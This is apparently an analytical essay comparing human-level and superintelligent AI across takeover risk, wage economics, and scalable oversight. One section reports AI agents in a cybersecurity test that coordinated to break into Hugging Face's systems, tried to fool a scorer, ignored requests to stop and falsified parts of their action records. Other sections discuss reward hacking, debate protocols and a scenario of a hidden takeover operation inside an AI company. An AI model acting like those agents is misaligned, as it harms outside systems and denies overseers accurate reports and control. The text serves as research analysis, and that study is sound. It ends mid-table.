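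It is harder to show that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as an existential outcome only if people lose their influence for good and have no realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone does not meet that standard, because the council could hire accountants again, and voters could make it do so. Reversing course gets harder once competitors also depend on AI, because a town or country that gave it up would fall behind the others. Human-level AI could therefore start this process, but it is much less clear that it could make the result permanent, and no past case provides a good guide.

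### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a running copy of a model that can carry out a task by itself. The incident is some of the best evidence so far of what large numbers of agents can do together.

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. To measure what the agents could do, it had given them weaker safeguards than its public products have. It intended most of them to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident was mainly caused by an unreleased research model, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

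OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Before she joined the investigation, Cotra, who also wrote the forecasting report that Karnofsky used, had assumed that they were trying to steal the answers. But within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the problems, and they expected the scorer to check their methods as well. OpenAI later explained that the scorer did not check methods, so the attack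 could not have improved the agents' results.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed were among those 198. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) describes the combination of an unsolvable problem and a very large allowance of time and reasoning as a recipe for disaster.

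The agents were supposed to be working separately, but they cooperated surprisingly well. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group achieved things no single agent of similar ability could have. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of those active on the message board at the time joined in anyway. However, the agents also duplicated work, ignored one another's requests to stop, and sometimes came into conflict.

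Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and traced it largely with its own AI. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected systems and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, says that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public.

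OpenAI played almost no part in stopping the attack on Hugging Face. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs, and the others had learned little of use about the scorer. According to Forlini, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. At the time, some of OpenAI's agents were still gaining access to its own research systems. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the test. The company identified its agents as the attackers the next day and later locked away the research model.

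The Hugging Face breach gives reason to doubt that people would notice the warning signs of a takeover and act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. One OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant that was. Karnofsky had guessed that there would be warning signs and doubted that they would be enough.

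The incident also makes his assumption about cooperation more plausible. These agents formed a group without being told to, and most of those that came across it joined. They wanted to pass a test, not to gain power for its own sake. This fits Amodei's worry about strange but persistent behaviour better than it fits the idea of an AI with a secret plan.

The incident is weaker evidence about human-level AI. The agents found several previously unknown security flaws within days, so they were at least as good as human experts at this kind of work, and probably much faster. It would be more accurate to say that AI with very uneven abilities caused the incident. The incident also doesn't show that agents could keep control of anything for long, because they depended on OpenAI's computers throughout and had no headquarters.

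The investigation also had limits. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that some activity was missing from the records and that the investigators used other AI agents to help read the rest. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. These falsifications were small trials aimed at the scorer, but they could also mislead a human reader.

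Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, gives a more alarming personal view. She writes that, compared with the simple cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, leading agents will be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could interfere with the company's security and recruit later, more capable models. If the company and then governments handed more and more work to those models, the operation might eventually be able to take power.

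The attack on Hugging Face did not sway its chief executive, Clément Delangue, who in November put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. As Exame points out, his estimate is a personal judgement, and the incident does not provide a rate from which to calculate one. The same is true of Cotra's 50%. She has good evidence of how much worse the agents' behaviour has become, but how far they still are from a takeover is a guess, because the later steps require agents to stay hidden for a long time and these agents barely tried to hide from people.

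### Are human-level disasters recoverable?

People who focus on superintelligence can accept almost everything above. They would point out that Hugging Face repaired its systems and OpenAI tightened its safeguards. In MIRI's terms, this was an ordinary failure, which developers survive and learn from, and the main danger is the first failure that nobody survives. On this view, human-level AI matters mainly because it leads to something more capable. If misaligned AI does most of the research, it may pass its own goals on to its successors. Cotra's takeover scenario also involves later, more capable models, so her view is closer to this one than her 50% estimate suggests.

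Sienicki and Sienicki support part of this reply. They argue that limited systems can cause serious harm if enough people depend on them, but that this does not show such systems could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would probably leave many able to rebuild. Anyone who argues that human-level AI could end civilisation has to explain why the survivors would fail to rebuild.

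However, some "recoverable" outcomes are terrible. A war or an epidemic that killed a hundred million people would be recoverable in this sense, but preventing it would still be worth an enormous effort.

The reply also works less well for dangers that weaken the ability to recover. A government with an obedient AI police force could keep arresting the people who would otherwise overthrow it, perhaps for a very long time. The town council that can no longer read its own budget has lost some of its ability to change course.

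The more people depend on AIs, the harder it becomes to recover from an attack by them. OpenAI lost very little by shutting down a test in July. If AI were running hospitals, banks and power stations, switching it off could kill many people, and a government might hesitate for days before giving the order.

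## How do the economic problems change between the two levels?

Economists who write about AI mostly study jobs, wages and growth. Yudkowsky's 2013 essay *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, an imagined conversation about whether AI causes unemployment, argued that these are the wrong things to study if AI is going to become superintelligent. He wrote that self-improving AI would confront people with "wholly dissimilar questions".

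He accepted the standard economics of ordinary automation. Over four centuries, the share of people working on farms in developed countries fell from about 95% to 2%, and the rest found different work. He thought that an AI able to push people out of nearly every job would have to be advanced and general, and would soon improve itself far beyond human level. Firms take years to adopt a new technology, but an AI rewriting its own code would not face that delay. He therefore expected superintelligence to arrive before human-level AI had time to put most people out of work.

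Yudkowsky saw little sense in asking how someone with only a high-school education would compete for jobs once a superintelligence existed. In his view, it would look for the fastest way to gain power over the physical world rather than trade shares for an investment bank. He imagined it ordering custom proteins from laboratories by email and using them to build molecular machines, after which it would not need to buy anything. People would live well if its designers had made it care about them, but otherwise it would use their atoms for something else, and no one would be left to need a job. He compared asking about its effect on the labour market to asking how the Moon crashing into the Earth would affect trade between the US and China.

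Yudkowsky deferred to Hanson's analysis of what would happen to wages if AI advanced slowly through the human range and took over more jobs as it improved.

### From helping workers to replacing them

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* treats the economy as many jobs, where doing one better makes the others more valuable. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and people in other jobs gain. An architect, for example, earns more once calculations cost almost nothing, because she can finish more buildings. But computers keep getting cheaper and take over more jobs. Once a machine can do everything the architect does, nobody will pay her more than the machine costs.

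In Hanson's simplest model, output is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. Labour is the sum of human workers, *H*, and machines intelligent enough to replace them, *U*. In a competitive economy the wage is αY/L. As long as intelligent machines are too expensive to build, *U* is zero and the wage is αY/H, which rises with output per person. Once they are worth building, investors keep adding them until a worker earns only what a machine costs to use. Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, so wages would too. Someone earning $30 an hour at the turning point would earn less than $1 ten years later.

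The economy would grow faster than ever, because firms could build new workers as quickly as they needed them. Under fairly cautious assumptions, growth in Hanson's model rises from 4.3% a year before the turning point to 45% after it, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. People who owned a constant share of the world's capital would get rich quickly while wages collapsed.

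The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result without assuming a particular formula for output. He assumes that computers can do any work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Some work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and he calls this bottleneck work. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay the same size without limiting growth, and he calls it supplementary. The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, because otherwise the fixed number of people would limit growth.

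From then on, a worker earns what the computing needed to replace her would cost. If replacing her for an hour would take $5 worth of computing, she earns $5 an hour. People in unautomated supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them, since firms would otherwise automate those jobs. Wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

Human-level AI workers could be scarce at first, which would make a large difference to what people can earn alongside them. Restrepo quotes estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers in 2023. On those figures, the computers of 2023 could have replaced only 1,000 to 100,000 people. Karnofsky's assumption of 10^14 operations per second for each AI copy would raise that to ten million. The world has added a great many chips since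 then, but they may not be enough to prevent an initial shortage.

### Designs and meals

Suppose an AI can produce 40 designs or cook 8 meals in an hour, and a person can produce one design or cook one meal. The AI is better at both. But the AI gives up five designs for every meal it cooks, whereas the person gives up only one. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in cooking, and according to the theory of trade, both sides gain if she cooks and the AI designs.

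If AIs are scarce and a design sells for $10, an hour of an AI's time is worth $400. Nobody would spend that hour cooking 8 meals unless each meal sold for at least $50. A person who could earn only $10 an hour by designing can therefore charge up to $50 for an hour's cooking, if customers are willing to pay that much.

Now suppose anyone can run another copy of the AI for $2 an hour. Firms add copies until a design costs 5 cents and a meal costs 25 cents.

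| | AIs are scarce | Copies cost $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a design | $10 | 5 cents |
| Price of a meal | Up to $50 | 25 cents |
| Most a person can earn in an hour | $50 | 25 cents |

The person still has a comparative advantage in cooking, so she should still cook. But comparative advantage only determines which job suits her best, not whether that job pays enough to live on.

Restrepo explains why AIs would cook too, instead of leaving cooking to people the way countries leave some goods to their trading partners. If only people cooked, the supply of designs would grow every year while the supply of meals stayed fixed, until meals became valuable enough to make it worth having AIs cook as well. Trade theory allows for this, because when one country is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and its costs set the prices.

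At a wage of 25 cents, an hour's work still buys one meal, because AI has made meals cheap too, and it now buys five designs instead of one. Restrepo proves more generally that total real wages cannot fall below their level before AI, because any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and live as they did before.

The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Our cook also needs ingredients, a kitchen and somewhere to live. If the owner of a data centre will pay more for the land than she can, she has nowhere to set up her zone. Restrepo acknowledges this exception, though he expects AI to increase the supply of energy and usable land. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) is less reassuring. In it, fixed resources such as minerals can hold back growth and lead to a collapse in wages. Yudkowsky pointed out that horses went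 through something like this when cars arrived, because their work became worth less than the cost of keeping them. For people who own nothing, the price of land and food may matter more than whether they can find a job.

Restrepo's comparison also starts from an economy with no automation. In *Discussion*, a commentary on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that today's economy is already partly automated. Workers could gain from the whole transition and still lose from the part that remains.

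### Work that might stay with people

AI may remain expensive for some kinds of work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one of Restrepo's assumptions so that physical work is far more expensive to automate than mental work. Moravec's paradox is the old observation that mathematics is easy for computers and walking is hard, roughly the opposite of people. If an AI needs a robot that costs $400 an hour to cook 8 meals, a human cook can again charge up to $50 a meal, even while designs sell for 5 cents. People could keep physical jobs for a long time, and would keep them permanently if computing power stopped growing, but they would earn good wages only while robots stayed expensive.

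Someone also has to check what AI produces. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human checking, rather than the cost of automation, limits growth. Firms that run large numbers of unchecked AI agents would get output that looks valuable but does hidden damage. Checking could employ many people while AI is about as capable as they are, but it looks like a poor career if AI becomes so capable that people can no longer judge its work.

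Other work is valuable because a person does it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian argue that a machine that ran 100 metres in two seconds would not replace Olympic sprinters, because spectators want to see what people can do. Restrepo doubts that this preference extends very far. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human.

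Even a modest preference for being served by humans could make a large difference to wages. In one version of Hanson's model, labour's share of income falls from 25% to 5% instead of to zero, and output doubles every 27 months. If that fall happened all at once, wages would drop to a fifth of their old level, then grow with the economy and recover in about five years.

Jobs serving other people can support workers only if some customers have another income, from shares, land or the state. If people could earn only by serving one another, they would run out of money as they bought goods made by AI. Hanson makes this condition explicit, saying that human wages rise with the economy only if the owners of capital place a high value on services that only people can provide.

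### Evidence from wages and jobs

The history of automation is less reassuring than the farming figures suggest. The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Yudkowsky that Britain's industrial machinery dates from the 1770s or 1780s, but workers did not see large wage gains until the 1840s. A reader objected that steam power did not spread through most industries until the 1830s, which would make the delay much shorter. In research that Thompson and colleagues cite, Autor and Thompson found that wages tend to fall when automation takes over the most expert parts of a job. For example, an accountant who no longer does the difficult sums may keep her job but face competition from people with less training.

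Thompson and colleagues also give reasons to expect slow automation. They cite a 2024 study of computer vision that estimated people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Halving a cost every year for twenty years reduces it about a millionfold, so the estimate can apply only to tasks that are now extraordinarily expensive to automate. Recent progress has weakened another of their examples. In 2025 they noted that the best AI scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, while the average person scored 62%. They thought such tasks might greatly delay AGI. Within about a year, GPT-6 Astra was doing well on the next version of the test.

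Present employment figures cannot show whether Hanson is right about the long run. His model predicts that wages rise while computers do few jobs and fall only after computers can replace workers, so high employment today is compatible with a collapse later. Conversely, Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that a theory about future AI is no reason to blame current AI for current unemployment.

Wages could also fall suddenly. Restrepo distinguishes two paths to full automation. If computing power is the main limit, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If AI's abilities are the main limit, there is enough computing power for firms to use each new ability as soon as it works. Translators might then earn unusually high wages until AI learns the last part of their job, when their pay would drop at once to the cost of the computing that replaces them.

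Many disagreements about growth come from assuming different levels of AI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compare forecasts that range from a few per cent of extra output over a decade to explosive growth. They say the forecasts differ mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. The low forecasts cover only models such as GPT-4. They may be good estimates of those models' effects, but they are little help in predicting an economy with human-level AI.

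### Would a misaligned superintelligence trade or take?

People often compare humanity's position beside a superintelligence to that of ants beside humans. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin mention the hopeful reply that even a superintelligence has better things to do than some kinds of work, so it might gain by trading with people. But the workers in Restrepo's paper live in a market economy where nobody can simply take what they produce, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might be able to do so.

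The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that it would often choose not to. He grants most of what people like Yudkowsky assume. His superintelligence cares nothing for human welfare and wants resources that people own, such as zinc for making paperclips. He then considers a series of cases, each worse for people than the last.

In Thompson's first case, people can still punish theft. As long as they lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc instead. Next, he supposes the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals. If it takes too much, people move their mines and factories to a rival's territory, so it takes a moderate amount. Without rivals, the AI resembles a secure dictator, who taxes his subjects instead of robbing them because people who lose everything stop producing.

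In the last case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. An AI that wants more has to pay them in advance, as some traders in precolonial Africa did with farmers they could easily have robbed. It will pay if it is patient enough to prefer getting the zinc later to getting whatever it could now by ignoring people.

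Thompson concludes that complete plunder requires three conditions at once:

- people cannot credibly punish the AI
- they have no rival to flee to
- the AI cares too little about the future

The third condition depends on the AI's discount factor, *δ*, which is the value it puts today on one dollar due in a year. Let *S* be what it gains by seizing everything now, *s* its yearly income after that, and *T* its yearly income if it leaves people producing and takes a share. It leaves them producing if

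T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

which, when *S* is larger than *s*, is the same as *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*. Suppose that seizing everything brings in 500 once and nothing afterwards, and that leaving people to produce brings in 40 every year. The AI prefers the yearly 40 if its discount factor is above 0.92. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can make backups of itself.

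The result changes if the AI can use what it seizes.

| Yearly income after seizing everything | Discount factor needed to leave people producing |
|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0.92 |
| 20 | Above 0.96 |
| 35 | Above 0.99 |
| 40 or more | Seizure always wins |

If the AI could earn 100 a year by running the mines and factories itself, it would seize them however patient it was. More patience would increase its gain from doing so. With a discount factor of 0.92, taking everything is worth 1,650 and sharing is worth 500. With a factor of 0.99, the figures are 10,400 and 4,000.

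Thompson's paper does not answer this objection. He assumes from the start that the AI earns less after seizure than it would by taxing people. He defends this assumption in a footnote, using comparative advantage to argue that a superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc but would rather spend its effort on something like interstellar engineering. This is the scarce-AI case from the example of designs and meals. If the superintelligence could build a simple mining machine with almost no effort, leaving the work to people would save it almost no effort. People would also be using land and electricity that the machine could use better.

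His conclusion comes closer to the problem by considering an AI that needs nothing from people. He argues that it would have little reason to steal from them but might still harm them, for example through pollution. People could then pay it to stop, and they would be willing to pay more the worse the harm was. But payment won't work if the AI doesn't want anything they can offer. An AI that has no use for human workers may also still want the land they live on, which was the point of Yudkowsky's remark about atoms.

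The model is therefore most reassuring about AI that still depends on human industry. An AI that ran on chips from human factories and electricity from human power stations would lose a lot by plundering the people who ran them. As AI gets better at running factories by itself, it would earn more after plundering people, so they are less protected. Thompson's argument is thus weaker for the vastly superhuman systems in his title than for AI near human level.

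Avoiding plunder would not necessarily make life good. Thompson accepts that his patient AI might enslave people, and argues that it would then provide food, healthcare and education if these made them more productive. Some safety researchers want to build AI that cares only about the short term, because it would have less reason to seek power, but Thompson points out that in his model this kind of AI is the most likely to take everything at once.

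### If superintelligence does what its owners want

Yudkowsky's happy ending, in which an AI cares about people in general, doesn't address who owns the AI. An AI that reliably does what its developers intend might make them extremely rich and leave everyone else to live on whatever they choose to share. This is the distribution problem from the human-level case on a much larger scale, so the economic questions at the two levels are not wholly dissimilar.

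Sharing the output would be arithmetically easy. Under Hanson's 45% growth, the economy would be about 90 times its present size after ten years, and a 1% tax would raise almost as much as everyone on earth produces today. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) similarly proposes giving workers a small share of the rising output. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. O'Neill and colleagues favour a wealth tax and a basic income, and want AI to be held in common. They also doubt that such rapid growth would be good for anyone, because past gains in efficiency have usually led people to produce and consume more.

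Whether any of this would happen depends on politics, especially once governments no longer rely on workers. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian warn that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power. A government that got nearly all its revenue from those companies might find it hard to raise their taxes by even 1%. It would be easier to settle how to share the gains before the shareholders become that powerful.

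Even if everyone shared in the output, someone would have to decide how much risk to accept for it. In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) asks when people should stop developing an AI that brings rapid growth but might also kill everyone. His answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption improves life as much as the last, people should accept a great deal of risk. Jones says in *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, that he was surprised people with these preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 50-fold rise in consumption.

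For example, suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Suppose also that a year of life is worth 6 at today's living standards, and that each year of growth adds 0.1. Continuing for another year then gains 0.1, with an expected loss of 1% of what life is worth. The gain exceeds the loss until life is worth 10, because 1% of 10 is 0.1. This takes 40 years, by which time people consume about 50 times as much as they do today. The chance that humanity survives that long is 0.99^40, or about two in three.

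The acceptable risk is far lower if the value of extra consumption falls faster as people consume more. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) puts it at 2% or less for people who are somewhat more averse to risk. He gives the example of a fourth flat-screen television, which nobody needs. Such people's wellbeing has an upper limit however much they consume, and Jones finds that they should be cautious even when AI could bring unlimited growth.

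People should accept much more risk if AI also cures diseases. Jones calculates that even quite cautious people would accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI halved death rates, because they care only about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or AI. That is a reasonable way to think about one's own death, but extinction, unlike cancer, also prevents all later generations from existing. Anyone who cares about that should accept much less risk than Jones's figure suggests.

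These calculations also assume that AI's benefits and dangers come together. Hanson's rapid growth comes from machines that only replace human workers. If human-level AI could provide most of the growth and many of the cures, the case for building superintelligence would depend only on its additional benefits. For people who were already wealthy and no longer died of cancer, those benefits might not justify even a small risk of extinction.

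Reducing the risk also costs money. Henry Thompson cites a later estimate by Jones that it is worth spending at least 1% of national income every year to avert catastrophic risks from AI. For comparison, Jones puts the amount in effect spent on reducing deaths from Covid at 4%.

### Could the human-level problems be skipped?

Yudkowsky thought that superintelligence would arrive before AI could cause mass unemployment. In *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, Karnofsky makes a related argument that does not depend on an intelligence explosion. If AI replaced the more than three million truck drivers in the US, most would find other work, as people have after previous waves of automation. They would stay unemployed permanently only if AI outperformed them at essentially everything anybody would pay them to do, including looking after old people and intricate manual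 work.

An AI that could do all that would be extremely capable, and Karnofsky finds it odd to expect that it would need several more decades before it could do the work of scientists and engineers. He thinks the order may be reversed, because research requires less physical skill and less contact with people than many low-paid jobs. AI might then transform science, or threaten humanity's existence, before it made anyone permanently unemployable. Progress since he wrote fits this fairly well, since AI now writes most of Anthropic's code but still cannot do physical tasks like laundry.

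This is a good argument that lasting mass unemployment may never arrive as a separate stage, but it applies less to other economic problems. The cook who earns 25 cents an hour is not counted as unemployed. Designers could lose most of their income and become carers long before AI could do everything carers do. Karnofsky sets temporary displacement aside because it has always been part of economic life, but losing a career at fifty is still a serious problem, and Restrepo's sudden transition could end careers across whole professions at once.

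Yudkowsky's prediction about timing has held up less well than his reasoning about jobs. He did not expect human programmers to improve general AI gradually through the range of ordinary human ability. They have been doing roughly that for several years, though unevenly, and companies have been selling each new version. Businesses have therefore had some time to adopt AI before superintelligence. How much more time they get depends on how long AI stays near human level.

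If Karnofsky is right about the order, employment could remain high until shortly before superintelligence arrives, or even afterward. Mass unemployment might therefore come too late to warn people that AI is becoming dangerous.

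## Which safety problems change when AI far exceeds its overseers?

If employment gives little warning that AI is becoming dangerous, people will have to find the danger by examining the AI and its work. Today they do this roughly as they would with a new employee, by reading what it produces, correcting it, and trusting it with more if it does well.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI to write a program that calculates each patient's dose of a blood thinner. A pharmacist who can program could probably find any serious mistake in the code within a few days. Some years later, a health ministry asks a vastly superhuman AI how to eradicate malaria. The AI proposes releasing an engineered microbe that lives in mosquitoes, and the ministry has to decide whether to go ahead even though no biologist can follow the 40,000 pages of biology supporting the proposal.

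### Four things developers rely on

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This works only if people can judge the output. The pharmacist can do so, but the ministry's reviewers can tell only whether the malaria plan is clearly written and sounds reassuring, so an AI that learned from their ratings would learn to write clear, reassuring plans.

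The OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an AI that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted, whether it was safe to run, or whether the AI was answering questions about it honestly.

People can sometimes check work that they could never have done. A computer can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, no matter how capable its author is. People can therefore supervise an AI that proves theorems even if it is far better at mathematics than they are, as long as they have stated the theorem correctly.

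Developers also rely on trial and error. The hospital can run its program alongside the pharmacists for a month and compare the doses without anyone understanding the code. This method still works when an AI is far more capable than its overseers, provided that people see the results quickly. The ministry could test its microbe in a sealed laboratory and then on a remote island, but it would miss any effect that took ten years to appear, and the microbe might spread beyond the island.

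Trials are only useful if they resemble real use. A hospital can test an AI on thousands of old patient records because next week's patients will mostly be like last year's. But a more capable AI has options that it never had in training, so earlier tests can become out of date as it improves. MIRI compares this to the human taste for sweet and fatty food, which led people to good nutrition until they invented junk food. It expects training to give AI goals that are similarly unreliable stand-ins for what developers want.

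Finally, developers rely on surviving their failures. If the dosing program harms a patient, the hospital can withdraw it and find the fault. Whether a failure is survivable depends on both the AI's job and its ability. A simple program that controlled nuclear missiles could cause an unsurvivable failure, while a superintelligence that could do nothing except prove theorems might not.

These four safeguards can partly replace one another. Reviewers who can't follow a plan can rely on trials, and if the trials are unrealistic, they can start small and recover from surprises. The ministry is in trouble because it can't rely on any of the four. With human-level AI, people usually keep some of them, though there can still be too much work for reviewers to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no research on how to extend human oversight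 to the quantity of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much people achieve. Better AI can widen the gap by creating more work to check, or narrow it by helping with the checking.

### Reviewing with help from AI

Scalable oversight methods let weaker overseers judge the work of more capable AI, often with AI assistance. The simplest is AI-assisted review, in which one model lists possible faults in another model's work. For example, if a model writes a 5,000-line program to calculate drug doses, a second model might flag line 3,112 for confusing pounds with kilograms. A pharmacist then only has to decide whether that's true, instead of searching the whole program for mistakes.

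*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier findings that critiques written by AI models help people notice flaws in summaries and code, although the models also invent flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, adds a reply. Two AIs defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. In the malaria case, one AI might argue that the microbe cannot infect people and the other that it can. Each attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the dispute narrows from 40,000 pages to a chapter, then a table, and perhaps the question of whether one protein sticks to human cells, which a laboratory can test. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent can choose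 where to attack.

But a dishonest debater might build what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long argument whose mistake neither side can find, even if the honest debater is sure there is one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes theoretical progress on this problem through new rules for what debaters may claim and how the judge should evaluate their claims. Such proofs depend on the judge following the rules, so experiments with real judges matter too.

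In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison experiment, a single AI argued for one of the statements, true or false, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

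Debate seems to help people, but those who had read both sides scored only about eight points above the 50% expected from guessing. They also had more room to improve because they started below 50%. With roughly a hundred people per experiment, the nine-point difference between the two final scores could easily be due to chance. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

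Style can also sway the judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use a trick such as extra length, jargon or fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whichever suspect it accused.

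The researchers kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be larger than a typical attempt would produce. But an AI that had practised winning debates for months would probably find better tricks. If both sides learned them, the tricks would partly cancel out, though verdicts might then depend more on style and less on evidence.

Experiments with AI judges show more clearly when debate works. Elasky and colleagues paired five strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three of the pairs, a critic improved the judge's verdicts, making the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong answer. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique helped about as much as a full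 debate.

So a gap in ability between critic and judge is not a problem in itself, and debate seems to need one. But the judge has to be able to check what the critic points out. A critic of the dosing program can name a patient who would get the wrong dose, and the pharmacist can work through that case by hand. If a critic of the malaria plan objects that page 31,000 overlooks a reaction between two compounds nobody has ever made, the ministry may have no way to check.

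### Training with a weaker judge

The experiments above used debate to assess finished answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it at Google DeepMind to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding the rewards. They used the correct answers only to measure the model's accuracy.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure called reward hacking. When the model also had to play a critic attacking the solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model that trained on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference:

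(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The improvement is small, but it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because without the true answers nobody can tell when to stop training before accuracy falls.

The judge was only modestly less able than the model it was training, and could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The researchers also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because critics that could write freely won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. A critique of that length can point out a slip in algebra, but it may be too short to explain what is wrong with page 31,000. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict the players.

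These scalable oversight protocols are still mostly experimental. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Chains of overseers

People could supervise a superintelligence indirectly, through a chain of AIs. They would supervise an AI slightly more capable than themselves and, once they trusted it, have it supervise one slightly more capable still, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often such a chain would succeed.

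They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player with rating *A* beats one with rating *B* with probability

1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Equally rated players each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower than their opponent wins one game in eleven. The researchers measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap there means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

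The researchers then had models play four games in which one side was the overseer and the other tried to defeat it. They fitted lines showing how skill at each role rose with general ability, and used them to estimate the overseers' chance of success across a 400-point gap, assuming the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseers have to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
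| Mafia | Identify a secret killer through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
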